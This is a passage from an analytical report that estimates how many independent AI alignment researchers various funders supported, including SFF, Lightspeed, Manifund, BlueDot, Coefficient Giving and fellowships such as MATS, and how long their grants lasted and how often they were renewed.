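Payor's award is much larger than the rest and could have paid for more than one person. The low count includes him because the SFF later listed him by his full name as the leader of his own research. There is no such evidence for Wang ($244,500) or Carey ($191,000). Both grants are labelled "AI Safety Research", but grants this large may have gone to teams, so they are included only in the high count.

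The high figure includes eleven other rows. Five are awards of $20,000 or less, such as $10,800 for Pope and $20,000 for Khan's work on using debate to oversee AI systems. Four have a surname but an unclear topic: "Hebbar Cognition Theory", "Haddad Automating Experts", "Dupuis Cyborg Cognition" and "Fox Agency Research". Hebbar's award of $269,200 is the largest on either list, and could be for conceptual alignment research or something quite different. The other two rows, "Shard Theory Model Internals" and "LLM Safety Research", have suitable topics but no surname.

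Neither count includes two grants with suitable topics. "Greene Lab Cognitive Oversight" went to a laboratory. "Raffel Alignment Methods Review", for $111,000, was probably for Colin Raffel, a computer science professor who would have had a university salary. Some recipients in the counts may also have been students or university staff, but a surname isn't enough to tell.

Hu's $10,600 award for upskilling and three awards for research on AI policy and regulation clearly belong in the broad count. The high figure for that count also includes awards for cybersecurity, for coordination among alignment researchers, and for a project on using investors' environmental and social standards to promote AI safety.

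The median award is $75,500 in the low narrow count and about $68,000 in the high one. The table doesn't list the grants' durations, so we cannot convert these amounts into annual rates. An award of $88,000 might have covered six months or two years.

The SFF's table omits the purpose of nearly all these awards, and its list of all its recommendations doesn't supply it, because none of the 24 possible narrow recipients appears there for 2023. The list does include organisations that Lightspeed funded, but only their second tranche. For example, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience received $339,900 from Lightspeed, of which $316,900 was in the first tranche, and the list shows only the remaining $23,000. Anyone relying on that list would conclude that the round supported no independent researchers.

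Many of the people Lightspeed funded probably applied to the LTFF too. A commenter on the launch post thanked the organisers for making the form so compatible with the LTFF's. The LTFF's narrow count for 2023, based on its public tables, is 38 to 70 people. Together the two funders supported at least 38 people that year if everyone in Lightspeed's low count also had an LTFF grant, and about 94 if nobody had both. The true figure is very unlikely to be at either extreme.

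### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's own grants

The SFF limited grants to charities when it announced its first round in 2019 (*Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until*). It did not fund individuals directly, so a researcher had to belong to a charity, found one or persuade one to act as sponsor. Individuals still need a sponsor, but companies in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia can now apply as well (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026).

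The SFF also only publishes recommendations, and the donor or another body pays the grants. It requires no reports from grantees and generally doesn't track what they do afterwards. As a result, its tables usually describe a researcher's grant as "general support" and give no duration.

As this suggests, the SFF funded almost no individuals for most of its history. Its 2024 round has 80 rows, and none is clearly a grant to an independent researcher. One grant supports Professor Emma Pierson by name, but the recipient is the University of California at Berkeley. Two others, the grant for the Eisenstat project already mentioned and $135,000 for "AGI Inherent Non-Safety", could have gone to individuals or small teams. In earlier rounds, the grant most likely to have funded an independent researcher is $170,000 in 2022 for "Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs", which went through an institute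 for independent scholars.

In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth, $230,000 for David Lorell and $202,000 for Payor. Lightcone Infrastructure was the fiscal sponsor for Wentworth and Lorell, and the Good Forever Foundation was the sponsor for Payor.

Payor received more than the panel recommended. Before each round, SFF's "Speculators" can approve quick advance payments called Speculation Grants. SFF says more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. The advance is normally deducted from the final award, but if the advance is larger, it replaces the award. Payor had already been granted $210,000, so that is the amount counted here, and the total for the three researchers is $698,000.

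None of the three had to raise matching donations, a condition attached to about $9.7 million of that year's funding. The fairness panel gave nothing to any of them. Wentworth's largest share, $120,000, came from the freedom panel.

The fourth possible recipient in 2025 is the Eisenstat Research Program, whose recommended grant had grown from $103,000 to $593,000. Its name includes a person's surname, but the amount and the word "program" suggest that it had become a small organisation. Half the money was to go through MIRI, which makes it even less clear whether the work was independent.

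*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts 89 organisations with recommendations, and the SFF expected to distribute $34.9 million in all. The three clear cases account for only 2% of that sum. The SFF's rounds from 2021 to 2025 distributed about $129 million, excluding the Lightspeed awards, based on the round totals in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Roughly 0.5% of this clearly went to independent alignment researchers, all of it in 2025.

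Payor is the only clear case in 2026. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, had joined Tallinn as a funder, and together they gave $207,000 for Payor's research on the foundations of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as intended. Eisenstat's programme received $500,000. Petr Salaba received $26,000 for research on an unstated subject and is counted only in the high figure. Wentworth and Lorell are not on the 2026 list, so it is too early to call the three grants of 2025 the start of a trend.

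The SFF also makes grants outside the S-Process. In 2024 it set up an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications, and which paid two people with no sponsor. Haydn Belfield received $16,000 to top up a scholarship for work on the international governance of dangerous technologies, including AI. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz received $200,000 as an unconditional gift. Belfield's grant would belong in the broad count for 2024, but Mowshowitz's belongs in neither count because it had no stated purpose. The committee also supported Jacob Lagerros's work on prototype hardware for governing AI chips. That grant appears twice on the SFF's list, for $100,000 each time, and it is unclear whether there were one or two payments.

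In its early years, the SFF had a sister programme for individuals called Survival and Flourishing Projects, or sometimes SAF. It was a sponsored project of the charity Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, and its leadership overlapped with the SFF's. According to *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, the SFF generally funded charities and the sister programme generally funded individuals. The EA Forum's *Survival and Flourishing* describes the individual grants as smaller. The SFF's list doesn't include these grants because it covers only the S-Process and the Initiative Committee. Some independent researchers around 2020 may therefore be missing from every count here, though the money involved was probably small, since the SFF itself distributed only $5.4 million in 2020.

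### Tallinn's money in other funds

The SFF has reached many more researchers by giving to funds that accept individual applicants. It recommended $675,000 for the LTFF in the first half of 2021 and $1,417,000 in the second half. In late 2023 it recommended another $564,000, and Lightspeed added $197,659. These grants total about $2.85 million.

We can estimate how much of this money reached independent researchers, although we can't trace particular dollars through the LTFF. Narrow grants were between 10% and 15% of the LTFF's listed grants in 2021, 28% to 35% in 2022 and 36% to 49% in 2023. If the LTFF spent the first gift in 2021, the second in 2022 and the last two at its 2023 proportions, between $0.7 million and $1.0 million would have gone to people in the narrow count. This is at least as much as the three direct grants of 2025, and it was probably spread over many more people.

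None of this should be added to the SFF's count, because the LTFF chose these researchers and already lists them in its tables. Adding the funders' totals would be worse, because it could count the same dollar three times. The $197,659 from Lightspeed is included in Lightspeed's $9.62 million, in the $21.29 million that the SFF reported for its round (a total that includes Lightspeed's), and in the LTFF's payouts.

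The two amounts for the gift in the announcement for late 2023 total about $762,000. The cumulative list shows $692,000 for the same round because it leaves out Lightspeed's first tranche of $69,600.

Similar overlaps occurred in 2024, when the SFF recommended $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, hosted by the Centre for Effective Altruism's American charity, and $90,000 for Manifund. The safest method is to count each researcher under the fund that picked them and ignore transfers between funds.

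### What Manifund's regrantors paid for

Manifund has run its AI safety regranting programme since 2023, and sees it as a way to find opportunities that full-time grantmakers overlook. Manifund (2026) argues that a person's first $100,000 of grants will often be better than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone knows of a few good projects through their own work and contacts. Some regrantors also had experience elsewhere, such as Thomas Larsen, who had been a manager at the LTFF.

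The programme's 331 grants total $5.1 million. The Manifund index lists all 146 grants from the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. They went to 88 projects and total just under $2.0 million. AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations of AI, received seven grants from four regrantors, including four from Joel Becker.

Much of the money went to organisations. Forethought, which studies how the world might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors. Lyptus Research, a new safety group in Sydney, received $150,000. Lightcone Infrastructure received $135,000, and Apart Research, which trains new safety researchers, received $115,000. These four organisations received almost two fifths of the total. The regrantors also funded a feature film, a musical, a TikTok channel and a campaign against killing male chicks.

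The regrantor Marius Hobbhahn had wanted to fund individuals working on scheming, meaning AI systems that secretly pursue goals of their own. But he gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to Lightcone, which he thought was worth supporting even though it was outside that category.

Only one project that clearly meets the narrow rule received more than $20,000. Larsen gave $40,000 for "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models", an attempt to extract an understandable picture of the world from an AI system. Nine other projects have titles that describe alignment research but received $10,000 or less. These include work on reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the intended task ($8,000), and a comparison of ways to measure whether a model detects that it is being tested ($3,000). Grants of this size might cover a few weeks of someone's time or a moderate computing bill.

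Another 14 projects count only towards the high figure. Three regrantors gave a total of $80,000 for research on "acausal" interactions, in which AI systems influence each other's choices by reasoning about one another without communicating. One of the regrantors, Larsen, called the recipients a team, but the index doesn't show how many members it had or whether they had employers. A grant of $19,000 went to a project under the MATS training programme, which may also have been paying the researcher. Someone who uses the name "thebes" received about $21,000 for "model tinkering", which could be interpretability research or something looser. Hobbhahn also gave $20,000 for three months of full-time work on Inspect, a software tool for testing AI models. That grant paid for a person's time, but whether writing testing software is alignment research is debatable.

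The broad count adds some familiar types of grant, including $32,000 from Becker for a three-month career change into AI safety. Several people received between about $500 and $2,000 to travel to a conference or present a poster. Becker's $38,000 grant for "General Career Support" counts only toward the high figure, because its title doesn't mention AI safety.

Even the high narrow figure is only $0.37 million, or 19% of the money in the cycle. Recent regranting seems to have helped independent researchers mainly through small payments. Fourteen of the 24 possible narrow projects received $10,000 or less in total, and hardly any of the researchers could have lived on a Manifund grant for a year.

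### The earlier regranting cycles

Subtracting the 2025 cycle from the totals leaves 185 grants worth about $3.1 million for 2023, 2024 and early 2025. They went to 113 of the 201 projects, or slightly more if some projects received money in both periods. The average was at most about $27,000 per project, compared with $22,500 in the 2025 cycle. The number of grants per project was also about the same, so the funding pattern seems to have changed little.

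If the proportion of narrow projects was the same as in 2025, the earlier cycles included up to about 30 of them over roughly two years. This estimate is rough because the regrantors changed and each had their own interests.

Manifund's examples from 2023 include two grants that paid for individuals' time. Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch gave Bloom $25,000 for six months of research. He used it to release a software library for interpretability and to work with Google DeepMind on a related project, and he later joined UK AISI. Becker gave Robert Long $7,200 for five weeks of work on AI consciousness, so that Long could do research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Bloom belongs in the narrow count. Including his LTFF and Lightspeed grants, he appears to have received $127,000 from three funders in 2023. Long studied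 whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, which is close to alignment but distinct from it.

Manifund chose these examples because they turned out well, so they are weak evidence about the typical grant. As in 2025, the larger grants among the 2023 examples went to organisations, though the 2023 organisations were younger. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, had launched only a few months before its first regrant and received $335,000 from three regrantors. Timaeus, a new research group, received $143,000 from four regrantors and used it to get started.

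An award to one or two named people may also pay for other people's work. In January 2024 Dan Hendrycks gave $190,000 to a project by a doctoral student and an undergraduate. They used the money to hire consultants, who wrote about 3,600 questions for a test of whether AI models know how to make dangerous weapons. Counting the grant as the two researchers' income would badly distort an average, since it was more than seven times the size of Bloom's.

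Regrants are also only part of the money that passes through Manifund, because other donors can give to the same projects. Among the largest projects in the index, Lightcone's had raised $238,000, including $135,000 from regrantors, and Apart's had raised $135,000, including $115,000 from regrantors. Forethought's $365,000 came entirely from regrantors. A count based on regrants therefore leaves out any researcher funded only by other donors on the site.

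## How much individual funding came from elsewhere?

Before 2026, the four funders seem to have made most of the grants to independent alignment researchers. They made a smaller share of the grants for study and career changes, because Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was also funding these on a large scale. In 2026 the four probably made only a minority of individual grants of any kind. BlueDot Impact, a British nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, has awarded more than 1,400 small and medium-sized grants, well above the LTFF's total over nine years.

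The amounts in the table come from BlueDot's *Grants*, blogger Scott Alexander's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), and Longterm Wiki's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*, which reproduces an Open Philanthropy grant entry.

| Source | Period | Grants, all purposes | $ million | Narrow: grants | Broad: grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, early-career support | two years from February 2022 | unknown | 4.83 | unknown, probably few | unknown |
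| BlueDot, career transition grants | spring to November 2026 | 84 | 5.3 | 0–84 | at most 84 |
| BlueDot, rapid grants | to November 2026 | 1,359 | 4.3 | unknown, probably few | at most 1,359 |
| ACX Grants | 2025 | 39 listed | 1.65 | 0–1 | 1–2 |

The upper limits for BlueDot are far too high to use as estimates. Its published totals include some biosecurity grants and some rapid grants for events, and do not separate these from grants for AI safety research.

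### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* supports people who want to work on global catastrophic risks, especially from AI and biology. It pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and time spent exploring a new career. Anyone in any country can apply at any time, and there is no fixed number of grants.

The examples of suitable applicants include a physics PhD who wants six months to work through a machine learning curriculum and try some interpretability projects, a management consultant who wants three months to explore other careers, and a professor who wants a year's sabbatical to look for ways to contribute to AI safety. The physics PhD's grant would pay for study but might also produce research.

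Coefficient Giving also profiles four past recipients. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft, and her grant paid for a master's degree in machine learning and a summer of preparation. Robi Rahman had four months of part-time self-study and internships. Cecil Abungu spent a year moving from constitutional law into AI governance, then received a second grant for a PhD. Bryce Cai received three to six months of living costs to move into technical AI safety, but changed his plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship.

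All four belong in the broad count but not the narrow one. Coefficient Giving presumably profiled these four because they did well afterwards, so they are weak evidence of how well the average recipient did. They are better evidence of what the programme pays for, because an independent researcher with good results would have been just as suitable to profile.

The Longterm Wiki entry, from February 2022, lists about $4.83 million over two years for early-career people to work or study in areas related to the long-term future. Open Philanthropy called this an estimate because tuition fees and exchange rates could change. The entry doesn't list how many people were funded or what share of them worked on AI. If the average award was about $63,000, as in BlueDot's career transition programme, the money would have supported about 77 people. The number would be lower if most of them took expensive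 degrees.

Open Philanthropy's $4.83 million is still large compared with the other records for those years. The LTFF in 2022 and 2023 and Lightspeed in 2023 together gave between $7.3 million and $9.5 million to people in the broad count. If all of Open Philanthropy's money went to AI safety, a count based only on the LTFF and Lightspeed misses 34–40% of the combined total. If half did, it misses 20–25%. The gap also covers years before and after 2022, since Abungu's first grant dates from early 2020 and the programme is still open.

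Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* explains that career support comes from a fund for work that cuts across several risks. Adding up only the separate AI fund's grants would therefore miss this support.

There is probably less double counting between the LTFF and Coefficient Giving than between the LTFF and Lightspeed. Coefficient Giving prefers applicants who can't find enough money elsewhere. It also asks recipients to report any other income during the grant and may reduce the award in response, so someone with a full LTFF stipend would have had trouble holding a full career grant at the same time.

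### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot's grants began as reimbursements. In 2024 it covered the project costs of course participants and facilitators, but its rules normally excluded payment for their time. BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* later reported 77 grants, averaging about $650. Most paid for computing or access to commercial models, so that people could test a model's behaviour or repeat a published experiment. BlueDot then raised the maximum grant to $10,000 and began to fund events and other projects.

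BlueDot's maximum grant is now $20,000, and its *Rapid Grants* lists time and living costs among the things a grant can cover. An application takes about 15 minutes and a decision about five days. All 1,359 grants average about $3,200, so most can't have supported anyone for long.

The low figures in the narrow count for Lightspeed and Manifund leave out awards of $20,000 or less, a rule that would exclude every rapid grant. The broad count has no such rule. If only a quarter of the rapid grants went to different people for qualifying purposes, that would still be about 340 people, three times the highest estimate for the LTFF in any year. The quarter is only an illustration, but unless the true share is very low, these grants would dominate a count of people in 2026, though they would matter much less to a count of money.

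BlueDot's career transition grants could be an important source of individual funding. BlueDot's *The Bridge* shows that the programme was still in development in March 2026. By late November, BlueDot had awarded 84 grants worth $5.3 million, or roughly ten a month. The LTFF's grants, counted broadly, never exceeded $3.7 million in a year.

According to BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*, a grant is normally between $20,000 and $200,000, and BlueDot agrees the amount and length with each person. Recipients must work on the transition full-time, without another job. They send weekly updates and regularly discuss with a staff member whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. Unlike Coefficient Giving's programme, BlueDot's generally won't pay for a master's degree or a PhD.

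Some of these 84 people may well be independent alignment researchers. The possible uses listed for the grants include producing research and establishing "a sustained independent contribution", and neither requires an employer. Others will be studying, working on policy or moving into biosecurity. The low estimate for the narrow count is zero because a grant whose stated purpose is a career change looks more like upskilling than research. A reader with access to the individual applications might still include a good number of these people in the narrow count.

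BlueDot will also spend less than it awarded, because recipients who find a full-time job during the grant return the remaining money. This could happen often, since the programme is meant to help people into jobs.

Much of BlueDot's own income comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the donors behind Coefficient Giving. Their foundation, Good Ventures, lists $25.6 million in general support for BlueDot in June 2025 (*Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"*). General support can pay for courses and staff as well as grants, so the amount that reached individuals is unknown, but adding the $25.6 million to BlueDot's payouts would count some dollars twice.

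In May 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that BlueDot would spend several weeks helping to evaluate its career applications. Coefficient Giving kept the final decision, so the resulting awards count as its own.

BlueDot's other grants don't belong in either count. They are $803,000 in 11 awards to journalists, writers and video makers, and $1.5 million in 19 awards to people starting projects or organisations.

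### ACX Grants and Lightcone Commons

ACX Grants is a prize-like programme for ambitious projects of all kinds, named after Alexander's blog, *Astral Codex Ten*. In 2025 it received 654 applications and funded 42. The published list has only 39 awards, partly because a few projects were still secret. Their subjects range from zinc-rich corn to free speech in Britain. The list doesn't include how long any of the grants last.

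Only one award plausibly adds to the narrow count. Adam Morris received $15,000 to train language models to report honestly on how they make decisions, which could help researchers check whether a model's stated reasoning is its real reasoning. *ACX Grants Results 2025* doesn't show whether Morris had an employer paying for the same work, so he counts only in the high narrow figure.

Aaron Silverbook received $5,000 for computing to generate about five thousand novels in which AI turns out well, on the theory that future models trained on them might behave better. Alexander first suggested the idea as a joke. The project is something like AI safety work, and the grant belongs in the high broad figure if one takes the theory seriously. David Rozado received $50,000 for research on political bias in language models, but he is a professor. Two other awards, worth $95,000 together, went to organisations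 that advise Australian and European policymakers on AI.

Manifund handled the payments for ACX Grants, but these awards were not regrants, so they don't overlap with Manifund's 88 projects. Even counted generously, they add only two people and $20,000.

Lightcone Commons could add many more recipients. It planned to announce its first recommendations around 22 October 2026, with $15 million to $25 million from several funders, and then to hold a round every three months. If it divided that money as Lightspeed did in 2023, it would add between 17 and 62 recipients to the narrow count. If it divided the money as the SFF did in its 2025 round, it would add between one and three.

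Lightspeed is probably the better guide, since Lightcone Commons is also open to individuals without a sponsor. But Lightcone Commons' funders each control their own money and don't have to support individuals.

Lightcone Commons will also make duplicates harder to spot. A researcher who applied to the LTFF could receive money from the LTFF, Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz at once through the platform. This should count as one person with one grant, even if every funder later lists its own share.

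### Fellowships

Fellowships are the hardest to classify. A fellow receives a stipend for several months of full-time research, may have no employer or university, and often does the same kind of work as people in the narrow count.

MATS and the fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic have both grown quickly. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the programme's largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS then added an autumn cohort, making three a year. It counted 446 past and present fellows when advertising the summer programme and 631 alumni when advertising the winter 2027 one. Anthropic planned a first cohort of 10 to 15 fellows, and more than 200 people have taken part in its programme since early 2025.

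| Programme | Length | Stipend | Stipend for the whole term | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | $15,000 | $12,000 in total |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | about $11,500 | $8,000 a month |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | $19,200 | up to $8,000 or $16,000 a month, by track |
| MATS extension | 6–12 months | $7,680 a month | $46,080–$92,160 | continued support |
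| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 a week | about $67,000 | about $15,000 a month |

MATS also covers housing, meals and travel during the main programme, so the difference in total support is smaller than the difference in pay. Anthropic's weekly figure is the US rate for cohorts starting in May and July 2026.

Counts of unaffiliated researchers usually exclude fellows because an institution selects them, supervises them and has a large say in what they work on. At MATS, fellows meet a mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet a research manager. In the stream that Anthropic researchers lead with colleagues from other organisations, mentors pitch projects, and fellows have about a week to try some before stating their preferences. The main mentor then makes the important decisions about milestones. One cybersecurity stream assigns the project's direction. Independent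 grantees, by contrast, propose their own projects and may have nobody responsible for noticing if the work goes badly.

This argument is weaker for some fellows than for others. In a MATS stream on the mathematical foundations of agency, the mentor and fellows choose topics together, and MATS expects all its fellows to become more independent during the programme. BlueDot's career grantees also have check-ins and weekly reports, but it would be odd to call them affiliated with BlueDot for that reason. The clearest difference is that a fellow joins an existing research programme, while a grantee brings their own plan.

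The MATS extension is much closer to an independent grant. It lasts six to twelve months, fellows can work remotely, and MATS accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply for it. The LTFF used to fund such continuations too. The narrow count includes people who continued a project with LTFF money but not those who did so on a MATS stipend. If MATS has taken over this role, the number of independent researchers could appear to fall even if just as many people do the work.

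Including fellows at their recent numbers would multiply the total for a year like 2023 by between four and nine. MATS added 185 people between the two advertisements, which were at most about a year apart, and Anthropic's 200 fellows over roughly a year and a half come to about 130 a year. Allowing for a few people who did both, that makes about 300 fellows a year. In 2023, the LTFF and Lightspeed together supported between 38 and 94 people in the narrow count.

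Headcounts exaggerate the difference, because most fellowships are short. At 12 weeks for each MATS fellow and four months for each Anthropic fellow, the 315 places amount to about 86 years of full-time work. If half of the 185 MATS fellows stayed for another six months, they would add about 46 years. Some of the work would be on governance, security or biosecurity, which the narrow count excludes even for fully independent researchers.

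Stipends for 315 places would cost about $11.5 million a year at the summer 2026 MATS rate and Anthropic's American rate, and Anthropic would pay about three quarters of that. The LTFF's narrow grants in 2023 came to at most $2.6 million.

For these reasons, fellows are better shown on a separate line than added to either count. The narrow count covers people who choose and run their own research, and 300 fellows would far outnumber them. But a count of how many people can do alignment research without a permanent job should include the fellows.

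### The Transformative AI Fund and the case for organisations

The growth of fellowships and career grants is part of the reasoning behind the Transformative AI Fund, the LTFF's successor. EA Funds argues that the field already has many ways to find and develop people, including fellowships, courses and upskilling grants, but far fewer ways to start new organisations. It also expects much more money from people who have become rich through AI, citing Nan Ransohoff's estimate that they could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended giving in all fields. Organisations can use more of this money than a single researcher can, because they can hire people and run several projects at once.

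Founders of new organisations are scarce. EA Funds thinks more people would start organisations if doing so were easier, since a would-be founder now has to choose between months of uncertain fundraising and a safe job. A pilot can depend on a first grant of $25,000, and many large funders don't make grants that small. Because organisations take time to grow, EA Funds wants to support them before the larger sums arrive.

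BlueDot has made 84 career transition grants and only 19 seed grants, and has spent more than three times as much on the career transition grants. But some people who receive individual support go on to found organisations. MATS credits its alumni with founding more than 30 initiatives, and Robert Long started Eleos AI after receiving a small Manifund grant. A fund that wanted more organisations might reasonably begin by paying promising people to work alone for a while.

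Most of the support for individuals that EA Funds describes is also for people entering the field. A MATS fellowship lasts about three months, and BlueDot's larger grants are for career transitions. Someone who has already made that transition and wants to spend several more years on an unusual research idea has fewer sources of funding. The many courses and fellowships do little for that person, and a new organisation will help only if it hires them.

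The Transformative AI Fund intends to take applications from individuals at any time, partly because an open call finds projects that no funder would have thought to request. It also aims to answer quickly, since applicants who wait too long may settle for a PhD or a safer job. Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, is an adviser.

The fund began with a seed grant of about $1 million and hopes to raise several times more. Its grants will typically be below $150,000, and it expects to make very few above $300,000. The initial $1 million would pay for six grants of $150,000 or forty of $25,000, and individuals will compete for them with new organisations and existing ones that have a new project. EA Funds promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026 and plans to break grants down by cause and size in these reports. The reports would also need to separate individuals from organisations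 to show how many independent researchers the fund supports.

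## How long does a grant last, and how often is it renewed?

LTFF grants to individuals most often lasted six months, and about three quarters of those with a stated term lasted six months or less. Roughly a quarter of the named people the fund supported in 2022 had a second grant by April 2024. The best-documented repeat grantees each had about fourteen months of funding in total, usually with an apparent gap between the two grants.

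The table sorts the 247 grants in the high version of the broad count, from January 2022 to April 2024, by the duration given in their descriptions. Bergal and colleagues list 157 of them, and Zhang and colleagues list the other 90.

| Stated term | 2022 | 2023 | January–April 2024 | Total | Share of stated terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 6% |
| 3–5 months | 10 | 24 | 14 | 48 | 32% |
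| 6 months | 16 | 32 | 9 | 57 | 38% |
| 7–11 months | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 5% |
| 12 months | 13 | 10 | 1 | 24 | 16% |
| Over 12 months | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3% |
| No stated term | 64 | 31 | 2 | 97 | – |
| All grants | 110 | 110 | 27 | 247 | – |

A grant whose description mentions only a summer or a semester counts as having no stated term. Part-time grants count at their full stated length, so Magdalena Wache's nine months of part-time research count as nine months.

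Six months is by far the most common grant length. The next most common are four months and a year, with 24 grants each, followed by three months with 19. Another reader would classify some of the mixed grants differently, but far too few to change which length is most common. The median is also six months, and the mean is 6.6. Another length was more common only in early 2024, when ten grants were for four months and nine were for six.

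Two grants in five have no stated term. According to Zhang and colleagues, applicants usually wrote the grant descriptions themselves, so a term appears only if the applicant thought to include it. Only two of the 36 grants made from January to May 2022 have a stated term, compared with 70% of those made later. About one in six of the grants without a stated term paid for equipment, computing, a course or travel, where a term would mean little. The others include some large stipends, such as the $120,000 for research on truthful AI, which could have covered one or two years.

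### What each length paid for

The shortest grants mostly paid for one small, definite task. Alfie Lamerton had a month to review the literature on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Sam Marks and two others had three weeks to review alignment research agendas, and an anonymous grantee had 40 hours to finish a paper on governing AI through computing power. Bart Bussmann had a more open-ended two months to find out whether technical alignment research suited him and choose a direction. He only had to write a reflection on how it went.

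Twelve of the 48 grants lasting three to five months let people continue work they had begun at MATS, eight of them in the first four months of 2024. Matt MacDermott received a three-month grant to continue his work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it is to be an agent. Arjun Panickssery received a four-month grant to study how language models' ability to recognise their own writing affects safety.

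These extensions used to be longer. In 2022 the LTFF funded three people for six months each to continue MATS research and David Udell for a year. In early 2024, two of the ten extensions lasted six months and the rest were shorter. The reports don't explain the change. The fund had less money per applicant by then, which may have contributed. The programme's schedule may have contributed too, since several of the four-month grants were for a single extension phase, MATS 5.0.

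Six months was the usual length for a first independent project. Joseph Bloom's grant, which gave him time to follow up an early result, is typical. But six-month grants also paid for study alone. Samuel Nellessen spent his teaching himself machine learning, and Nathaniel Monson's was for moving from another field into alignment, with a professor to advise him. You therefore can't tell from a grant's length alone whether it paid for research or upskilling.

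People with a track record often received one-year grants. John Wentworth and Udell each received two in this period, and Samuel Brown and Nicky Pochinkov each received a six-month grant followed by a twelve-month one. However, at least five of the 24 one-year grants went to people who were training or changing careers, such as Luca De Leo, who was funded to study and get into AI safety research. Another three paid for a year of a degree. One-year grants also became rarer. They made up 28% of grants with a stated term in 2022 and 13% in 2023, and there was only one in early 2024.

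Only five grants lasted longer than a year, and two of those supported doctoral or dissertation work. Of the other three, Zhengbo Xiang's lasted 18 months, and John Burden's gave him two years to study the risks of large foundation models. The last was a two-year stipend for Vanessa Kosoy, half of it paid by MIRI. The fund had given Kosoy a similar amount in late 2020, so the two grants together may have covered half her income for about four years. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the second grant, had engaged little with her very technical research and relied mainly on good references.

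A grant's stated term is its planned length, and the grantee may need less time. Gabriel Mukobi, for example, needed less than his nine months of tuition support. Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas each received a grant with no term, for research they had already done.

### Terms at other funders and in later records

Neither Lightspeed nor the SFF published how long its grants to individuals last. Manifund gives a length only when a project's title includes one. Two of the 88 projects in its 2025 cycle have such titles, and both are for three months. One is for a career change into AI safety, and the other is for full-time work on the testing software Inspect. The regrantor Marius Hobbhahn paid for the Inspect work in two equal parts, in August and September 2025, under the same title, so adding up the lengths listed for each payment would count the same three months twice.

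The 2023 examples Manifund describes range from five weeks for Robert Long to six months for Bloom, who had already been an independent researcher for six months.

The LTFF's later terms are hard to trace. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* includes an entry from the fund's database for a three-month stipend for Liam Patell to do independent AI governance research, dated to the second quarter of 2025. The LTFF's *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a fictionalised list of applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected, includes a six-month stipend for someone to continue independent AI safety research. Both fit the earlier pattern, but two cases are far too few to show whether typical terms changed after April 2024.

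### Who received a second grant

The two long lists include 171 people under the broad count, which covers members of small teams. Matching names and their obvious variants across the lists identifies 24 of them (14%) with more than one grant.

That figure underestimates how often people's grants were renewed, since someone first funded in March 2024 had almost no time to receive another. The 76 people named on a grant in 2022 are a fairer group, because they all had at least 16 months to receive another. Eighteen of them did (24%). Two of the eighteen, Josiah Lopez-Wild and Francis Rhys Ward, received only small sums towards equipment or a PhD. If those two are not counted as renewals, the share is 21%.

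The length of the first grant seems to have made little difference to whether someone received another. Four of the fifteen people named on six-month grants in 2022 received another grant, compared with three of the ten on one-year grants.

For ten of the 24 repeat grantees, every grant has a stated term. In the last column below, each term is assumed to have begun in the month of the award.

| Person | Awards, with months covered | Total months | Apparent gap, months |
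|---|---|---|---|
| Amrita Nair | July 2022 (3), February 2023 (3) | 6 | 4 |
| Kristy Loke | September 2023 (2), September 2023 (6) | 8 | none |
| Quentin Feuillade-Montixi | April 2023 (4), November 2023 (6) | 10 | 3 |
| Aidan Ewart | October 2023 (6, part-time), March 2024 (4) | 10 | none |
| Sviatoslav Chalnev | July 2023 (6), April 2024 (6) | 12 | 3 |
| Garrett Baker | October 2022 (12), March 2024 (3) | 15 | 5 |
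| Samuel Brown | July 2022 (6), May 2023 (12) | 18 | 4 |
| Nicky Pochinkov | September 2022 (6), October 2023 (12) | 18 | 7 |
| David Udell | October 2022 (12), December 2023 (12) | 24 | 2 |
| John Wentworth | September 2022 (12), January 2024 (12) | 24 | 4 |

The average total is 14.5 months. If this holds for all the repeat grantees from 2022, and everyone else in that group had one grant of average length, the average person had eight or nine months of LTFF funding up to April 2024. This figure is rough because many of the 2022 grants have no term.

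Eight of the ten appear to have gone between two and seven months without LTFF money. Some of these gaps are probably not real, because a grantee may start late or have savings, another funder or a temporary job. Pochinkov's seven-month gap, however, ran from March to October 2023, through the worst of the fund's cash shortage. The count includes renewals that arrived several months late, but a researcher who needed the income might not have waited for one.

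The fund's own account of Logan Smith's grants does not match its public lists. Zhang and colleagues describe two years of support at $40,000 every six months, which would be four grants, but the lists contain only three, in January 2022, September 2022 and October 2023. Either the description is slightly imprecise or the lists are missing a grant.

### Alexander Turner's awards

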